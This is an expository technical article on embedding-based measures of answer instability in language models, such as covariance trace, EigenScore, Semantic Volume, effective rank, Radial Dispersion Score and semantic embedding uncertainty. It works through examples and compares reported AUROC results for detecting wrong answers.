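# Embedding variance and low-similarity penalties as measures of local instability in language models

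## Representations, similarity and the meaning of local instability

Embedding variance and low-similarity penalties measure how much a language model's answers or internal states change when someone repeats a question or rewords it slightly. Both are computed from vectors, which are lists of numbers that represent the texts or internal states. Embedding variance measures how far a set of vectors spreads around its average. A low-similarity penalty is a score that rises as the vectors become less alike. Researchers use both as warning signs. For example, if a model names three different people in reply to a question with one right answer, a reader can tell that at least two of the replies are wrong without knowing the right answer.

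### From text to vector

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer computes one vector per token, called the token's hidden state. In decoder models, the type behind most chat systems, a hidden state depends on the token and everything before it. The model turns the final layer's hidden state at the last position into probabilities for the next token, picks one, and repeats the process. A twenty-token answer from a model with thirty-two layers produces 640 hidden states, often with several thousand numbers in each.

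Comparing whole answers requires one vector per answer. An embedding is a vector that represents a whole text, and pooling reduces the text's many hidden states to one embedding. Mean pooling averages the hidden states of all tokens. Last-token pooling keeps only the final token's hidden state, because only that token has the whole text to its left. *Resource-Efficient Adaptation of Large Language Models for Text Embeddings* (2025) also tested a variant that appends an end-of-sequence token and uses its hidden state. Without further training, this variant did consistently worse than last-token pooling.

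The case for using the last token is reasonable, but a single position must then represent the whole text. *Hierarchical Token Prepending* (2025) reports that an early token's influence on the final position can fade quickly with depth, and that last-token embeddings got sharply worse as inputs grew longer, while mean pooling held up better. Suppose two answers differ in one name near the start, followed by sixty identical tokens. Mean pooling gives the name's position about a sixtieth of the weight, though later hidden states also carry some trace of the name. Last-token pooling depends on how much of that trace reaches the final position.

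The other route uses a separate model, called an encoder, to turn the language model's finished answer into an embedding, without using the language model's hidden states. As Baidya (2026) explains in *Choosing a Text Embedding Model*, the encoder computes a vector for every token and pools these into one vector of fixed length, which the user compares with others. This works even when the hidden states are unavailable, as with most commercial models. But the encoder's training determines which texts it places close together. Baidya notes that an encoder trained to place paraphrases close together will not necessarily place a question close to its correct long answer, because their wording is so different.

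The usual comparison is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors *a* and *b*:

cos(*a*, *b*) = (*a* · *b*) / (‖*a*‖ ‖*b*‖)

Cosine similarity multiplies two vectors entry by entry, adds up the products, and divides the sum by the product of the vectors' lengths. For (3, 4) and (4, 3) this gives 24/25, or 0.96. For (3, 4) and (6, 8) it gives 1, because the vectors point the same way and the result doesn't depend on their lengths. Perpendicular vectors score 0. Some methods, including the one in *LLMs Uncertainty Quantification via Adaptive Conformal Semantic Entropy* (2026), first scale every embedding to length 1, which doesn't change the cosines.

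In *Improving Uncertainty Quantification in Large Language Models via Semantic Embeddings* (Grewal, Bonilla and Bui, 2024), the encoder scored two sentences about mitochondria supplying cells with energy at 0.974, and two differently ordered accounts of ice melting and then boiling at 0.893. These scores mean little outside that encoder. *A Survey on Uncertainty Quantification of Large Language Models* (2024) calls this dependence on the model a central challenge for similarity methods. Because of it, no universal cosine threshold can determine whether two answers count as the same.

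### Repeats and neighbours

The correct answer to "Who succeeded Arthur Balfour as Prime Minister?" is Henry Campbell-Bannerman, who took office in December 1905. If a model answers this question ten times, drawing each token at random from its probabilities, the ten answers form a sample set. In an invented example, six answers name Campbell-Bannerman, three name Herbert Asquith, who succeeded him, and one names David Lloyd George. The wording of the question is the same each time, so all the disagreement comes from the random draw.

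A neighbour set contains points near the original question. These can be paraphrases, such as "Who became Prime Minister after Balfour?", copies with a typing error, or the original with a little numerical noise added to its hidden states. The set can also contain the closest questions in a stored collection, such as who succeeded Lord Salisbury. The correct answer to that question is different (Balfour), so a good model's answers should vary somewhat across the set.

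Flouro and Chadwick (2026), in *Hallucinations Live in Variance*, separate the effect of wording from the effect of chance. They write several paraphrases of a prompt and have the model answer each by greedy decoding, which removes randomness by always choosing the most probable token. Their score is the share of paraphrases that yield the most common answer. If ten paraphrases of the Balfour question gave the invented six-three-one split, the score would be 0.6. Their distinction is more useful than their numbers, because they measured only one very small model, of 0.6 billion parameters, and are at a company with a compression method to promote.

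*Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) uses two coarser measures of disagreement. Its non-determinism rate is the fraction of questions whose paraphrases produce at least two distinct answers, so one different answer in ten counts the same as an even split. Its mismatch rate is the fraction of questions where the answer to the original wording differs from the majority answer across the paraphrases.

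The two kinds of set can give completely different results. A model might name Asquith in all ten samples for one wording of the question and Campbell-Bannerman in all ten for another. The answers then have no spread within each sample set but a large spread across the neighbour set.

### What counts as local instability

Local instability is a large change in a model's representation or answer when its output is resampled or its input changes slightly. It is "local" because it depends on the question. The same model may give different answers when asked who succeeded Balfour but always give the same answer when asked for the capital of France.

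*Measuring and Mitigating Local Instability in Deep Neural Networks* (2023) used "local instability" in an older sense, for classifiers whose labels flip between training runs. Datta, Nandi and colleagues trained the same small language model 50 times on commands to a voice assistant, changing only the random starting conditions. All 50 classifiers put "funny joke" in the right category, but "start house cleanup" received seven different labels and was labeled correctly in only 6 runs. They scored each command by its label entropy, −Σ *p* log *p*, where *p* is the share of runs that chose a given label. A command with a 90/5/5 split scores 0.39, and one with the same label every time scores 0. The variation came from retraining, whereas the measures now used on language models hold the trained model fixed and vary the sampled output or the input.

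Instability is different from error. Datta and colleagues point out that a command that gets the same wrong label in every run also has an entropy of 0. Language models similarly make stable errors, which are wrong answers repeated across samples. Answers can also vary without being wrong. *Variability Need Not Imply Error* (2024) makes this case for prompts with many adequate replies. For example, a model asked to name any Prime Minister of the 1900s could say Salisbury, Balfour, Campbell-Bannerman or Asquith and be right each time.

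Local instability also differs from low confidence, in the narrow sense of low probability on the tokens that the model produces. *Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) gives the example of a model that splits its probability between "France's capital is Paris" and "Paris is France's capital", so that each wording is less probable although the answer is the same. Conversely, among the voice commands studied by Datta and colleagues, "search for gluten free menus" received six different labels over the 50 runs, although the score on its correct label varied much less than for "start house cleanup" (a standard deviation of 0.06 against 0.17). Looking only at the variation in that score would have missed the instability of the first command.

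Distance from the training data differs from instability because it describes the input rather than the response. A model may give the same refusal, or the same invented answer, every time it is asked about a Prime Minister who never existed, even if the question is unlike anything in its training text. Datta and colleagues also treat confidence measures that account for differences between training and test data as largely independent of work on consistency.

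"Low-similarity penalty" describes a family of scores and has no single agreed definition. Grewal and colleagues subtract the average cosine similarity between all pairs of answers from 1. *Self-Judge* (2024) compares one original answer with each of several extra samples, takes the negative of the average cosine similarity, and calls the result "sampling variance", although the formula contains no statistical variance. Some measures don't need embeddings. One option in *LM-Polygraph* (2023) is the overlap between the words of two answers, and *SIMBA UQ* (2025) accepts any similarity between 0 and 1, with a preference for measures that treat answers as sets of tokens. A reported "variance" or "similarity penalty" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing its formula and which texts were compared.

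### When a wide spread is a good sign

Over different contexts, a wide spread goes with better prediction. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Predictive Power of Representation Dispersion in Language Models*, a paper at the 2026 ICLR machine-learning conference, took 100,000 text segments of 512 tokens each and ran them through models of several families. For *N* segments with final-layer vectors *E*₁ to *E*_N, they computed the average cosine distance over all pairs:

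*D* = 2 / (*N*(*N* − 1)) × Σ_{i<j} [1 − cos(*E*ᵢ, *E*ⱼ)]

They then sorted the segments by perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token. Perplexity is lower when the model predicts a text better. Groups of segments with lower perplexity had more widely spread hidden states. The pattern held for encyclopedia articles, news and medical papers, and it grew stronger in deeper layers.

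The spread also rose with the share of correct answers. Li and colleagues drew groups of 100 questions from ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, and varied the share that the model had answered correctly. For a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, the spread across the questions rose from 0.079 when every answer was wrong to 0.118 when every answer was right. Perplexity rose only from 15.8 to 16.3, so it could not have separated the groups. This result compares groups of different questions and does not provide a score for a single question.

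Grewal and colleagues apply the same formula, the average of one minus cosine similarity, to repeated answers, where a high value is a warning. Different texts should have different representations if the model distinguishes them, but ten answers to the Balfour question should have similar ones if the model has one answer to give. Kuhn and colleagues found evidence that varied answers are a warning. When they sampled ten answers per question from a 30-billion-parameter model, the answers had an average of 3.89 distinct meanings for trivia questions the model got wrong and 1.89 for those it got right.

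When we measure the spread of hidden states across a set of neighbouring inputs, we can't treat all of it as instability, because some of it is the model's ability to tell those inputs apart. Li and colleagues gathered 500 clusters of 100 passages each, where every passage in a cluster came before the same ten-token phrase. As a small Llama model trained and its loss fell, the distances within these clusters grew.

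It is harder to say whether spread causes good prediction. When Li and colleagues trained a small GPT-2 model with an added penalty on spread, perplexity after 1,000 steps was 101.7 at the best learning rate, compared with 83.0 without the penalty. Rewarding spread at the same learning rate lowered perplexity only to 82.0. A model therefore seems to need a minimum amount of spread rather than as much as possible. The paper does not draw a causal conclusion, and its evidence comes mainly from English text. The size of *D* also depends on where in the model one reads the vector. In the last block of GPT-2 Medium, *D* for the same chunks of text was about 0.66 after the attention step and 0.19 after the feed-forward step that follows it.

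### Semantic entropy and AUROC

Counting distinct meanings, as Kuhn and colleagues did, requires a rule for when two answers mean the same. Their method, semantic entropy, is the measure against which many embedding scores are compared, and it has three steps:

1. Sample several answers to one prompt.
2. Put two answers in the same group if each implies the other in the context of the question. A separate classifier for logical implication makes this judgement.
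3. Add up the probabilities within each group and take the entropy, −Σ *p* log *p*, over the groups.

In their example, a model asked for the capital of France gives "Paris" probability 0.5, "It's Paris" 0.4 and "London" 0.1. Entropy over the three strings is 0.94. Grouping the two Paris answers changes the probabilities to 0.9 and 0.1 and lowers the entropy to 0.33. A simpler version uses each group's share of the samples instead of the model's probabilities. With this version, the invented six-three-one split over Balfour's successor would have an entropy of 0.90.

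Semantic entropy does not depend on how far apart the groups are. Replacing Lloyd George with Napoleon in that split would leave the entropy at 0.90 but would probably change an embedding measure. Mutual implication is also a strict test. It failed for the two mitochondria sentences, which had a cosine of 0.974, because one added "in the body". Such splits make a stable model look uncertain.

Researchers mostly judge how well any of these scores detects wrong answers by reporting the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). *PoolBench* (Agarwal, 2026) describes the AUROC as a probability about rankings. For error detection, it is the probability that a random wrong answer scores higher than a random right one. Suppose a detector gives two wrong answers scores of 0.40 and 0.15, and three right answers scores of 0.20, 0.10 and 0.05. Of the six possible pairs of one wrong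 and one right answer, the wrong answer scores higher in all but one (0.15 against 0.20), so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so multiplying every score by ten leaves it unchanged, and a high AUROC does not show at which score to raise an alarm. Mistakes in the labels also affect it. Kuhn and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.83 for semantic entropy on trivia questions, but they counted an answer as correct when its word overlap with a reference answer passed a fixed level, which is a rough test of truth.

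The choice of pooling rule also affects AUROC. Agarwal compared 19 rules on three decoder models by using pooled hidden states to detect 17 properties of a passage, such as an academic tone. This is a different task from catching wrong answers. The best rule averaged an AUROC of 0.780, compared with 0.764 for last-token pooling, but the best rule's lead was larger on properties of moderate difficulty, at 0.042 to 0.113.

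## Variance across repeated answers to one prompt

Most measures of the spread within a sample set follow roughly the same five steps:

1. Sample *n* answers to the prompt, usually ten or twenty.
2. Turn each answer into an embedding, using either the model's hidden states or an encoder.
3. Centre the embeddings by subtracting their mean from each one.
4. Form the covariance matrix of the centred embeddings.
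5. Reduce the matrix to one number.

For embeddings *x*₁ to *x*ₙ with mean *x̄*, the covariance matrix is:

*C* = 1/(*n* − 1) × Σᵢ (*x*ᵢ − *x̄*)(*x*ᵢ − *x̄*)ᵀ

The matrix has one row and one column for each entry of the embedding. Its diagonal contains the variance of each entry over the *n* answers, and the other cells show how pairs of entries vary together.

The eigenvalues of this matrix describe the same spread without reference to the original axes. The largest eigenvalue is the variance along the direction in which the embeddings spread most. Each later eigenvalue is the variance along the direction of greatest spread perpendicular to all the earlier ones. Ten centred embeddings can spread in at most nine independent directions, so if each embedding has 4,096 entries, at least 4,087 of the 4,096 eigenvalues are 0. These zeros don't affect a measure that adds the eigenvalues, but a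 measure that multiplies them would always give 0 without some correction.

### Trace

The simplest reduction is the trace, which is the sum of the diagonal and also the sum of the eigenvalues:

tr(*C*) = 1/(*n* − 1) × Σᵢ ‖*x*ᵢ − *x̄*‖²

"Embedding variance" usually means the trace of the covariance matrix of the answers' embeddings. The trace depends on how far the embeddings are from their mean, but not on their directions from it. Because the distances are squared, an answer twice as far from the mean adds four times as much, so a single outlier can dominate the score.

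For embeddings of length 1, the trace equals one minus the average cosine similarity between pairs of answers. Some authors divide by *n* instead of *n* − 1, which doesn't change the ranking of prompts by trace if every prompt gets the same number of answers.

### Log-determinant

The determinant is the product of the eigenvalues, and its logarithm is the sum of their logarithms. To avoid taking the logarithm of 0, one adds a small constant α to every eigenvalue λᵢ, a step called regularisation:

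log det(*C* + α*I*) = Σᵢ log(λᵢ + α)

The log-determinant is the sum of the logarithms of the eigenvalues, so raising an eigenvalue from 0.001 to 0.01 adds as much to the score as raising one from 1 to 10. The score therefore rises most when answers begin to vary in a new direction. Even a slight variation of this kind can raise it substantially while barely changing the trace.

Two invented sets of five answers show the difference. Each answer's embedding is a vector of length 1 in a plane. In set A, four vectors point at 0 degrees and one at 90, as if four answers agreed and one was unrelated. In set B, the vectors point at 0, 15, 30, 45 and 60 degrees, so no two answers match but each is close to the next.

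The mean of set A is (0.8, 0.2). Four vectors lie at a squared distance of 0.08 from it and the fifth at 1.28. The five squared distances add up to 1.60, and dividing by 4 gives a trace of 0.40. The squared distances in set B add up to 0.65, for a trace of 0.16, so A is less stable by this measure.

The log-determinant gives the opposite result. Set A has eigenvalues of 0.40 and 0, because its vectors end at only two different points and all the variation lies along the line between them. Set B has eigenvalues of about 0.158 and 0.004. With α at 0.001 and natural logarithms, the scores are:

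- Set A: ln 0.401 + ln 0.001 = −7.82
- Set B: ln 0.159 + ln 0.0049 = −7.15

A leads by 0.92 on the larger eigenvalue, but B leads by 1.59 on the smaller one. A direction that contains about 2% of B's variance therefore determines the ranking. B varies in that direction only because vectors of length 1 end on a circle, so a row of them forms a curve.

The reversal also depends on α. When α is above about 0.0026, A has the higher log-determinant again. At 0.01, for example, the scores are −5.50 for A and −6.06 for B.

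Which ranking is more useful depends on the content of the answers. If the outlier in A names Lloyd George as Balfour's successor while the other four answers name Campbell-Bannerman, A contains a real disagreement, and B could just be five wordings of one answer. But if the vectors in B represent five different dates, B is the less reliable set.

### EigenScore

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *INSIDE*, introduced a log-determinant measure called EigenScore. They sampled *K* = 10 answers at a temperature of 0.5. Temperature controls how often the model picks less probable tokens, and 1 leaves the model's own probabilities unchanged. Their embedding for each answer was the hidden state of its last token in the middle layer. With these *K* embeddings of *d* entries each as the columns of a matrix *Z*, the score is:

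Σ = *Z*ᵀ *J*_d *Z*, with *J*_d = *I* − (1/*d*) **1 1**ᵀ

EigenScore = (1/*K*) log det(Σ + α*I*), with α = 0.001

Σ has one row and one column per answer, so it is only ten by ten. It can replace the much larger matrix built from the entries because the two have the same non-zero eigenvalues, apart from a scale factor due to their different divisors.

Chen and colleagues call Σ a covariance matrix, but *J*_d subtracts from each embedding the average of that embedding's own entries, rather than the usual mean across answers. For example, (3, 5, 10) has an average entry of 6 and becomes (−3, −1, 4). If ten answers all had the embedding (3, 5, 10), ordinary centring would reduce them all to zero, but *J*_d would leave ten copies of (−3, −1, 4), which produce an eigenvalue of 260.

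The cases in the paper's appendix confirm this. When asked which team had won the most Stanley Cups, LLaMA-7B incorrectly answered "the detroit red wings" every time. One of the ten eigenvalues was 5.235 even though the answers were identical, and the other nine were 0.001. The reported score of −2.63 is the average of the base-10 logarithms of these ten eigenvalues.

EigenScore is therefore not a trace, although one later paper describes it as one. For the ten identical answers, the eigenvalues of Σ add up to 5.24. Another question in the appendix, about where the body best absorbs iron, drew seven different replies, including "in the liver", "small intestine" and "fat", but its eigenvalues add up to only 4.87. If the trace were the measure, the varied answers would therefore count as more stable than the identical ones. EigenScore is correctly higher for the varied answers (−1.40) than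 for the identical ones (−2.63).

In the appendix's examples, the number of eigenvalues above the 0.001 floor matches the number of different strings among the answers. Identical strings have identical embeddings and add no new direction, but "small intestine" and "the small intestine" count as two directions. Each new direction raises EigenScore by moving one term of its sum above the minimum of −3.

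Differences in wording can affect the score more than differences in meaning. Asked when the Catholic Church stopped saying Mass in Latin, the model gave 1969 in nine of ten answers, but the wording ranged from "1969" to a full sentence about the Roman Missal. The score was −1.59. Asked who said "I will not go quietly into the night", the model named five different people, from Douglas MacArthur to Elvis Presley, and the score was −1.61. EigenScore therefore rated the Mass answers as slightly less stable than the quotation answers, even though they agreed far more. The largest eigenvalue mostly reflects what the answers share. Without it, the remaining eigenvalues add up to about 0.98 for the Mass question and 1.26 for the quotation, which gives the more sensible ranking, with the quotation answers as less stable. These are a few selected cases, so they don't show how often the problem occurs.

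Over whole datasets EigenScore did well. Chen and colleagues tested LLaMA-7B, LLaMA-13B and OPT-6.7B on four sets of questions. CoQA and SQuAD supply a passage that contains the answer, while Natural Questions and TriviaQA require the model to answer from memory. An answer counted as correct if an encoder gave it a cosine similarity above 0.9 to the reference answer. The AUROCs for LLaMA-7B were:

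| Dataset | EigenScore | Average word overlap between answers | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoQA | 0.804 | 0.748 | 0.641 |
| SQuAD | 0.815 | 0.749 | 0.575 |
| Natural Questions | 0.765 | 0.738 | 0.740 |
| TriviaQA | 0.827 | 0.826 | 0.836 |

EigenScore's advantage is clearest on the two datasets with passages. On TriviaQA, where most answers are a word or two long, comparing words did as well as comparing hidden states. Across the three models, EigenScore's AUROC ranged from 0.765 to 0.838.

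When Chen and colleagues counted an answer as correct only if it exactly matched the reference, the detector's AUROC for LLaMA-7B was 0.830 on CoQA and 0.839 on SQuAD. So labelling answers by embedding similarity, which might favour a detector that also uses embeddings, doesn't explain the result.

The figures in the table include a second technique, feature clipping, which limits extreme values in the model's next-to-last layer while it generates answers. Without clipping, EigenScore fell to 0.793 on CoQA and 0.759 on Natural Questions, so most of its performance comes from the score rather than the clipping. Clipping and scoring together took 0.06 seconds, far less time than generating the ten answers.

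### Semantic Volume

Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Volume*, developed a log-determinant measure that works without hidden states. They sample 20 answers at temperature 1, embed them with an encoder and scale each embedding to length 1. They then use principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data vary most, to reduce each embedding from 1,536 numbers to 20. With the shortened embeddings as the columns of *Ṽ*, the score is:

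log det(*Ṽ*ᵀ*Ṽ* + ε*I*), with ε = 10⁻¹⁰

Before regularisation, the determinant is the square of the volume that the answers' vectors span. For two vectors this volume is the area of a parallelogram, for three it is the volume of a slanted box, and the same idea applies in higher dimensions. For two vectors of length 1 at an angle θ, the determinant is sin² θ, which is 0.03 at 10 degrees and 1 at 90. Each further vector multiplies the volume by its distance from the space that the earlier vectors span. The score is therefore highest when each answer's vector is as far as possible from every combination of the others. The formula doesn't subtract the mean answer.

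An exact repeat adds no distance and makes the volume zero, so the formula needs ε. Small eigenvalues matter as much as large ones in a sum of logarithms, so ε can affect the measurement, although Li, Yu and colleagues argue that it is too small next to the largest eigenvalue to do so. If one of the 20 answers repeats another, one eigenvalue equals ε and contributes ln(10⁻¹⁰), or −23, whereas an eigenvalue of 0.01 would contribute only −4.6. When answers are short and the model often repeats itself word for word, Semantic Volume probably depends heavily on the number of exact repeats.

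This may be part of why it works, since a model that can answer a question correctly tends to repeat its answer. In the main test, Llama3.2-1B answered questions from TriviaQA and SQuAD, and Li, Yu and colleagues kept 2,500 right and 2,500 wrong answers from each dataset. They counted an answer as wrong when its ROUGE-L score, which measures word overlap with the reference answer, was below 0.3. Human judgments agreed with this rule on 95.1% of 1,000 examples.

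On TriviaQA, Semantic Volume reached an AUROC of 0.797, compared with 0.739 for semantic entropy and 0.733 for average word overlap between answers. On SQuAD, the corresponding figures were 0.688, 0.649 and 0.624. Over three repeated trials, Semantic Volume's AUROC had a standard deviation of 0.002 on TriviaQA and 0.006 on SQuAD, so random variation in sampling is unlikely to explain its lead. Skipping the reduction to 20 numbers lowered performance, although the method still beat various baselines. Most methods did slightly worse on answers from larger models.

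Both EigenScore and Semantic Volume have the same theoretical justification. Differential entropy extends entropy to continuous quantities, and for points drawn from a bell-shaped (Gaussian) cloud in *d* dimensions with covariance Σ it equals:

½ log det Σ + (*d*/2)(log 2π + 1)

If embedded answers formed such a cloud, the log-determinant would measure their entropy up to a constant. But answers to factual questions often form separate clumps. The six-three-one split over Balfour's successor, for example, would give three, one for each name.

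Li, Yu and colleagues present their score as a generalisation of semantic entropy because it also counts differences between answers within one group. This helps if those differences are small disagreements of fact, but if they are only in wording, the score counts variation that semantic entropy was designed to remove.

### Effective rank

The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions among its columns. It is of little use for answers, because two slightly different wordings already count as two directions. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Hallucination Detection with Effective Rank-Based Uncertainty*, used a smoother version. They put the embeddings, without centring them, into the columns of a matrix *A*. They then took its singular values σᵢ, which are the square roots of the eigenvalues of *A*ᵀ*A*, and treated them as shares of a total:

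*p*ᵢ = σᵢ / Σⱼ σⱼ

effective rank = exp(−Σᵢ *p*ᵢ ln *p*ᵢ)

The result is 1 when all the embeddings point the same way, and it equals the number of answers when they are all perpendicular to one another and equally long. Between these limits, it rises as the variation spreads more evenly across directions. Unlike a log-determinant, it changes very little when a tiny eigenvalue grows slightly, so it needs no α.

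Wang and colleagues interpret the effective rank as the number of distinct meanings among the answers. If the three names in the six-three-one split had perpendicular embeddings of length 1, the singular values would be √6, √3 and 1, and the effective rank would be 2.82. The exponential of the semantic entropy for the same split is 2.45. The effective rank is higher because taking square roots changes the shares from 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 to 0.47, 0.33 and 0.19, which gives the rare answer more weight.

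This interpretation is loose, however, because real embeddings also reflect wording. The eigenvalues in the *INSIDE* appendix allow a rough check, although that matrix has the unusual centring described above. They give an effective rank of about 4.2 for the Latin Mass question, where the answers named two years, and about 4.3 for the quotation, where the answers gave five names. The two ranks are in the right order, but the rank for the Latin Mass question is about twice the number of meanings.

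Wang and colleagues sampled ten answers at temperature 1 and used the last token's hidden state in the middle layer. Their datasets were TriviaQA, SQuAD, Natural Questions and BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions. Effective rank had the highest AUROC in 8 of the 12 combinations of model and dataset, but the averages were very close:

| Model | Effective rank | EigenScore | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
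| Llama-2-7b-chat | 0.764 | 0.762 | 0.759 |
| Llama-2-13b-chat | 0.755 | 0.752 | 0.750 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.777 | 0.771 | 0.774 |

Effective rank and EigenScore differ by only 0.002 to 0.006, which is too little to establish that one is better. Both are faster than semantic entropy. They took an average of 9.5 seconds per question, including the time to generate the answers, while semantic entropy took 11.7 seconds because it uses an extra classifier.

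In the same paper, Wang and colleagues also tested whether one answer could be enough. They computed the effective rank of its hidden states over each run of three consecutive layers. The average was about 1.9 for almost every answer, right or wrong, and the AUROC was only about 0.57. They argue that randomness from sampling hides the sign of missing knowledge within a single answer, and that comparing several answers reveals it. The poor AUROC fits this explanation but doesn't prove it, since another measure on a single answer might do better.

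### Radial Dispersion Score

Nguyen, Gupta and Le (2025), in *Distance Is All You Need*, went back to distances from the mean but stopped squaring them. Their Radial Dispersion Score uses encoder embeddings *u*ᵢ of length 1 with mean *ū*:

RDS = Σᵢ ‖*u*ᵢ − *ū*‖₁

The subscript 1 means the distance is the sum of the absolute differences between entries. An answer twice as far from the mean in the same direction adds twice as much to this measure and four times as much to the trace. A weighted version multiplies each distance by the model's normalised probability for that answer and uses the same weights to compute the mean, so improbable answers count less.

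Nguyen and colleagues object that the trace has an upper limit. With *n* as the divisor, it equals 1 − ‖*ū*‖², so it reaches its maximum of 1 whenever the embeddings average to zero. Two groups of answers pointing in opposite directions get the same trace as four groups pointing in four evenly spaced directions. Nguyen and colleagues argue that their score continues to rise in such cases.

The argument has two weaknesses. When the mean is zero, the Radial Dispersion Score is the sum of the absolute values of the embeddings' entries. That sum depends on how the embeddings lie relative to the axes and gives no further information about how much the answers disagree. The ceiling is also hard to reach. Nguyen and colleagues show that ten embeddings with a mean of zero must have an average pairwise cosine of −1/9, but answers to one question usually share a subject and some wording, so an average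 below zero is probably rare.

The experiments give better support. Nguyen and colleagues sampled ten answers at temperature 1 from Falcon3-7B, Gemma2-9B, Llama3.1-8B and Llama3.2-3B, and embedded them with MiniLM, a small encoder that produces 384 numbers per text. The questions came from two science sets (SciQ and the much harder GPQA Diamond) and two arithmetic sets. The average AUROCs over the 16 combinations of model and dataset were:

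| Measure | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| Weighted Radial Dispersion Score | 0.797 |
| Radial Dispersion Score | 0.789 |
| Same score with ordinary straight-line distance | 0.782 |
| Trace of the same embeddings | 0.776 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.697 |

Removing the squaring from the trace adds 0.006, switching to grid distance adds another 0.007, and weighting by the probabilities adds another 0.008. The differences between datasets are much larger. For Falcon3-7B, the unweighted score reached 0.947 on SVAMP, a set of arithmetic word problems, but only 0.675 on GPQA Diamond.

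The score sums each answer's distance from the mean, so individual answers can also be compared by their distances. Choosing the answer with the smallest distance gave an average accuracy of 63.3%, compared with 62.0% for self-consistency, which selects the most common answer.

### Sets A and B under the different measures

Applying each formula to the two invented sets gives these scores:

| Measure | Set A | Set B | Less stable |
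|---|---|---|---|
| Trace | 0.40 | 0.16 | A |
| Log-determinant, centred, α = 0.001 | −7.82 | −7.15 | B |
| Semantic Volume, without shortening the vectors | −67.69 | −68.06 | A |
| Effective rank | 1.89 | 1.80 | A |
| Radial Dispersion Score | 3.20 | 2.16 | A |

Semantic Volume is also a log-determinant, but it ranks the two sets in the opposite order from the centred version. Without centring, the two non-zero eigenvalues are 4 and 1 for set A, and 4.37 and 0.63 for set B. A's outlier counts as a second direction because the vectors at 0 and 90 degrees are perpendicular from the origin, whereas the same five points lie on one line when measured from their mean. The remaining three eigenvalues equal ε in both sets and don't affect the comparison.

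The table omits EigenScore because its centring does not work for two-dimensional vectors. It subtracts the average of each vector's two entries from both entries, which leaves only the difference between them, so all the vectors fall on one line.

Set B could gain further in a space with hundreds of dimensions, because its five different wordings can vary in four directions around their mean, while set A's two distinct strings can vary in only one. The two-dimensional example therefore understates how strongly a log-determinant responds to small differences among many answers.

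A different weakness of the Radial Dispersion Score is that it can change when all the vectors are rotated together, even though the angles between answers stay the same. Rotating set A by 45 degrees lowers the score from 3.20 to 2.26 but leaves the trace, log-determinant and effective rank unchanged. With 384 dimensions such effects may largely average out, and the version of the score that uses straight-line distance avoids them entirely.

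### How far the published results agree

Each of the four papers' own measures ranks first on average in that paper's main tests, but results for EigenScore differ widely. It averaged 0.75 to 0.77 in tests by Wang and colleagues but only 0.636 in those by Nguyen and colleagues. The latter average covers 12 combinations instead of 16 because Nguyen and colleagues report no EigenScore for Gemma2. Different questions and models explain some of the gap. The formula may explain more, because Nguyen and colleagues, unlike *INSIDE*, define EigenScore as the trace of the covariance matrix of hidden states. Implementations also use different vectors. By default, *OpenHalDet* (2026), a benchmark of methods for detecting false answers, averages the last layer's hidden states over all tokens.

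If their code follows their written definition, Nguyen and colleagues computed the same quantity, the trace, from both hidden states and encoder embeddings of the same answers. On the 12 combinations with both results, the averages were 0.636 for hidden states and 0.782 for the encoder. That gap of nearly 0.15 is about ten times the difference between the trace and the Radial Dispersion Score on those combinations. The choice of vectors therefore mattered far more than the formula in this experiment.

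## Penalties for low similarity between answers

The simplest low-similarity penalty is one minus the average cosine similarity over all pairs of answers. Grewal and colleagues proposed it in 2024 and called it Semantic Embedding Uncertainty (SEU).

SEU is 0 when all the embeddings point the same way and 1 when every pair is perpendicular. Grewal and colleagues wanted a less strict test than the one used in semantic entropy, which treats two answers as having the same meaning only if each implies the other.

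To compare the two measures, they sampled five answers per question at temperature 0.5 from three small chat models, using three sets of short factual questions. SEU's AUROC matched or beat that of semantic entropy in every combination. For one set, NQ Open, they also reported the share of answers that each measure would accept at its best cutoff:

| Model | Right answers accepted, SEU | Right answers accepted, semantic entropy | Wrong answers accepted, SEU | Wrong answers accepted, semantic entropy |
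|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 77.7% | 65.4% | 26.1% | 16.6% |
| Phi 3.5 | 75.7% | 66.7% | 22.0% | 17.4% |
| Mistral 7B | 73.5% | 55.7% | 32.9% | 22.6% |

SEU accepted more right answers but also more wrong ones, so much of its apparent advantage comes from a more lenient cutoff. The gap between the acceptance rates for right and wrong answers is a fairer comparison, and SEU widened it by 3 to 7 percentage points.

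Grewal and colleagues also built a faster version of SEU that needs only one answer. They fine-tuned each model to predict, as it writes an answer, a probability distribution over that answer's embedding. At each token they drew several vectors from this distribution and averaged their pairwise cosines. The score is one minus the median of these averages. This version generally did worse than SEU with five answers, although it came close for Mistral.

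### Why SEU equals embedding variance

For *n* embeddings *x*₁ to *x*ₙ of length 1, SEU equals the trace of the covariance matrix. To prove this, let *x̄* be the mean embedding and *c̄* the average cosine over all pairs.

1. Expanding the squared distances from the mean gives Σᵢ ‖*x*ᵢ − *x̄*‖² = Σᵢ ‖*x*ᵢ‖² − *n*‖*x̄*‖². Each embedding has length 1, so this equals *n* − *n*‖*x̄*‖².
2. The squared length of the sum of the embeddings is *n*²‖*x̄*‖² = Σᵢ Σⱼ *x*ᵢ · *x*ⱼ. The *n* products of an embedding with itself are each 1, and the other *n*(*n* − 1) products average *c̄*. Dividing by *n* gives *n*‖*x̄*‖² = 1 + (*n* − 1)*c̄*.
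3. Substituting this into the first result gives Σᵢ ‖*x*ᵢ − *x̄*‖² = (*n* − 1)(1 − *c̄*).
4. Dividing by *n* − 1 gives tr(*C*) = 1 − *c̄*, which is SEU.

Adding SEU to embedding variance therefore counts one signal twice. With weights *a* and *b*, the sum is (*a* + *b*) × tr(*C*), which gives the same prompt ranking and AUROC as tr(*C*) alone.

The equality fails when embeddings differ in length, as raw hidden states do. Two vectors with the same direction but lengths of 1 and 3 have a cosine of 1 and an SEU of 0, but a variance of 2. The variance then also measures differences in length, which may or may not relate to the answers' reliability.

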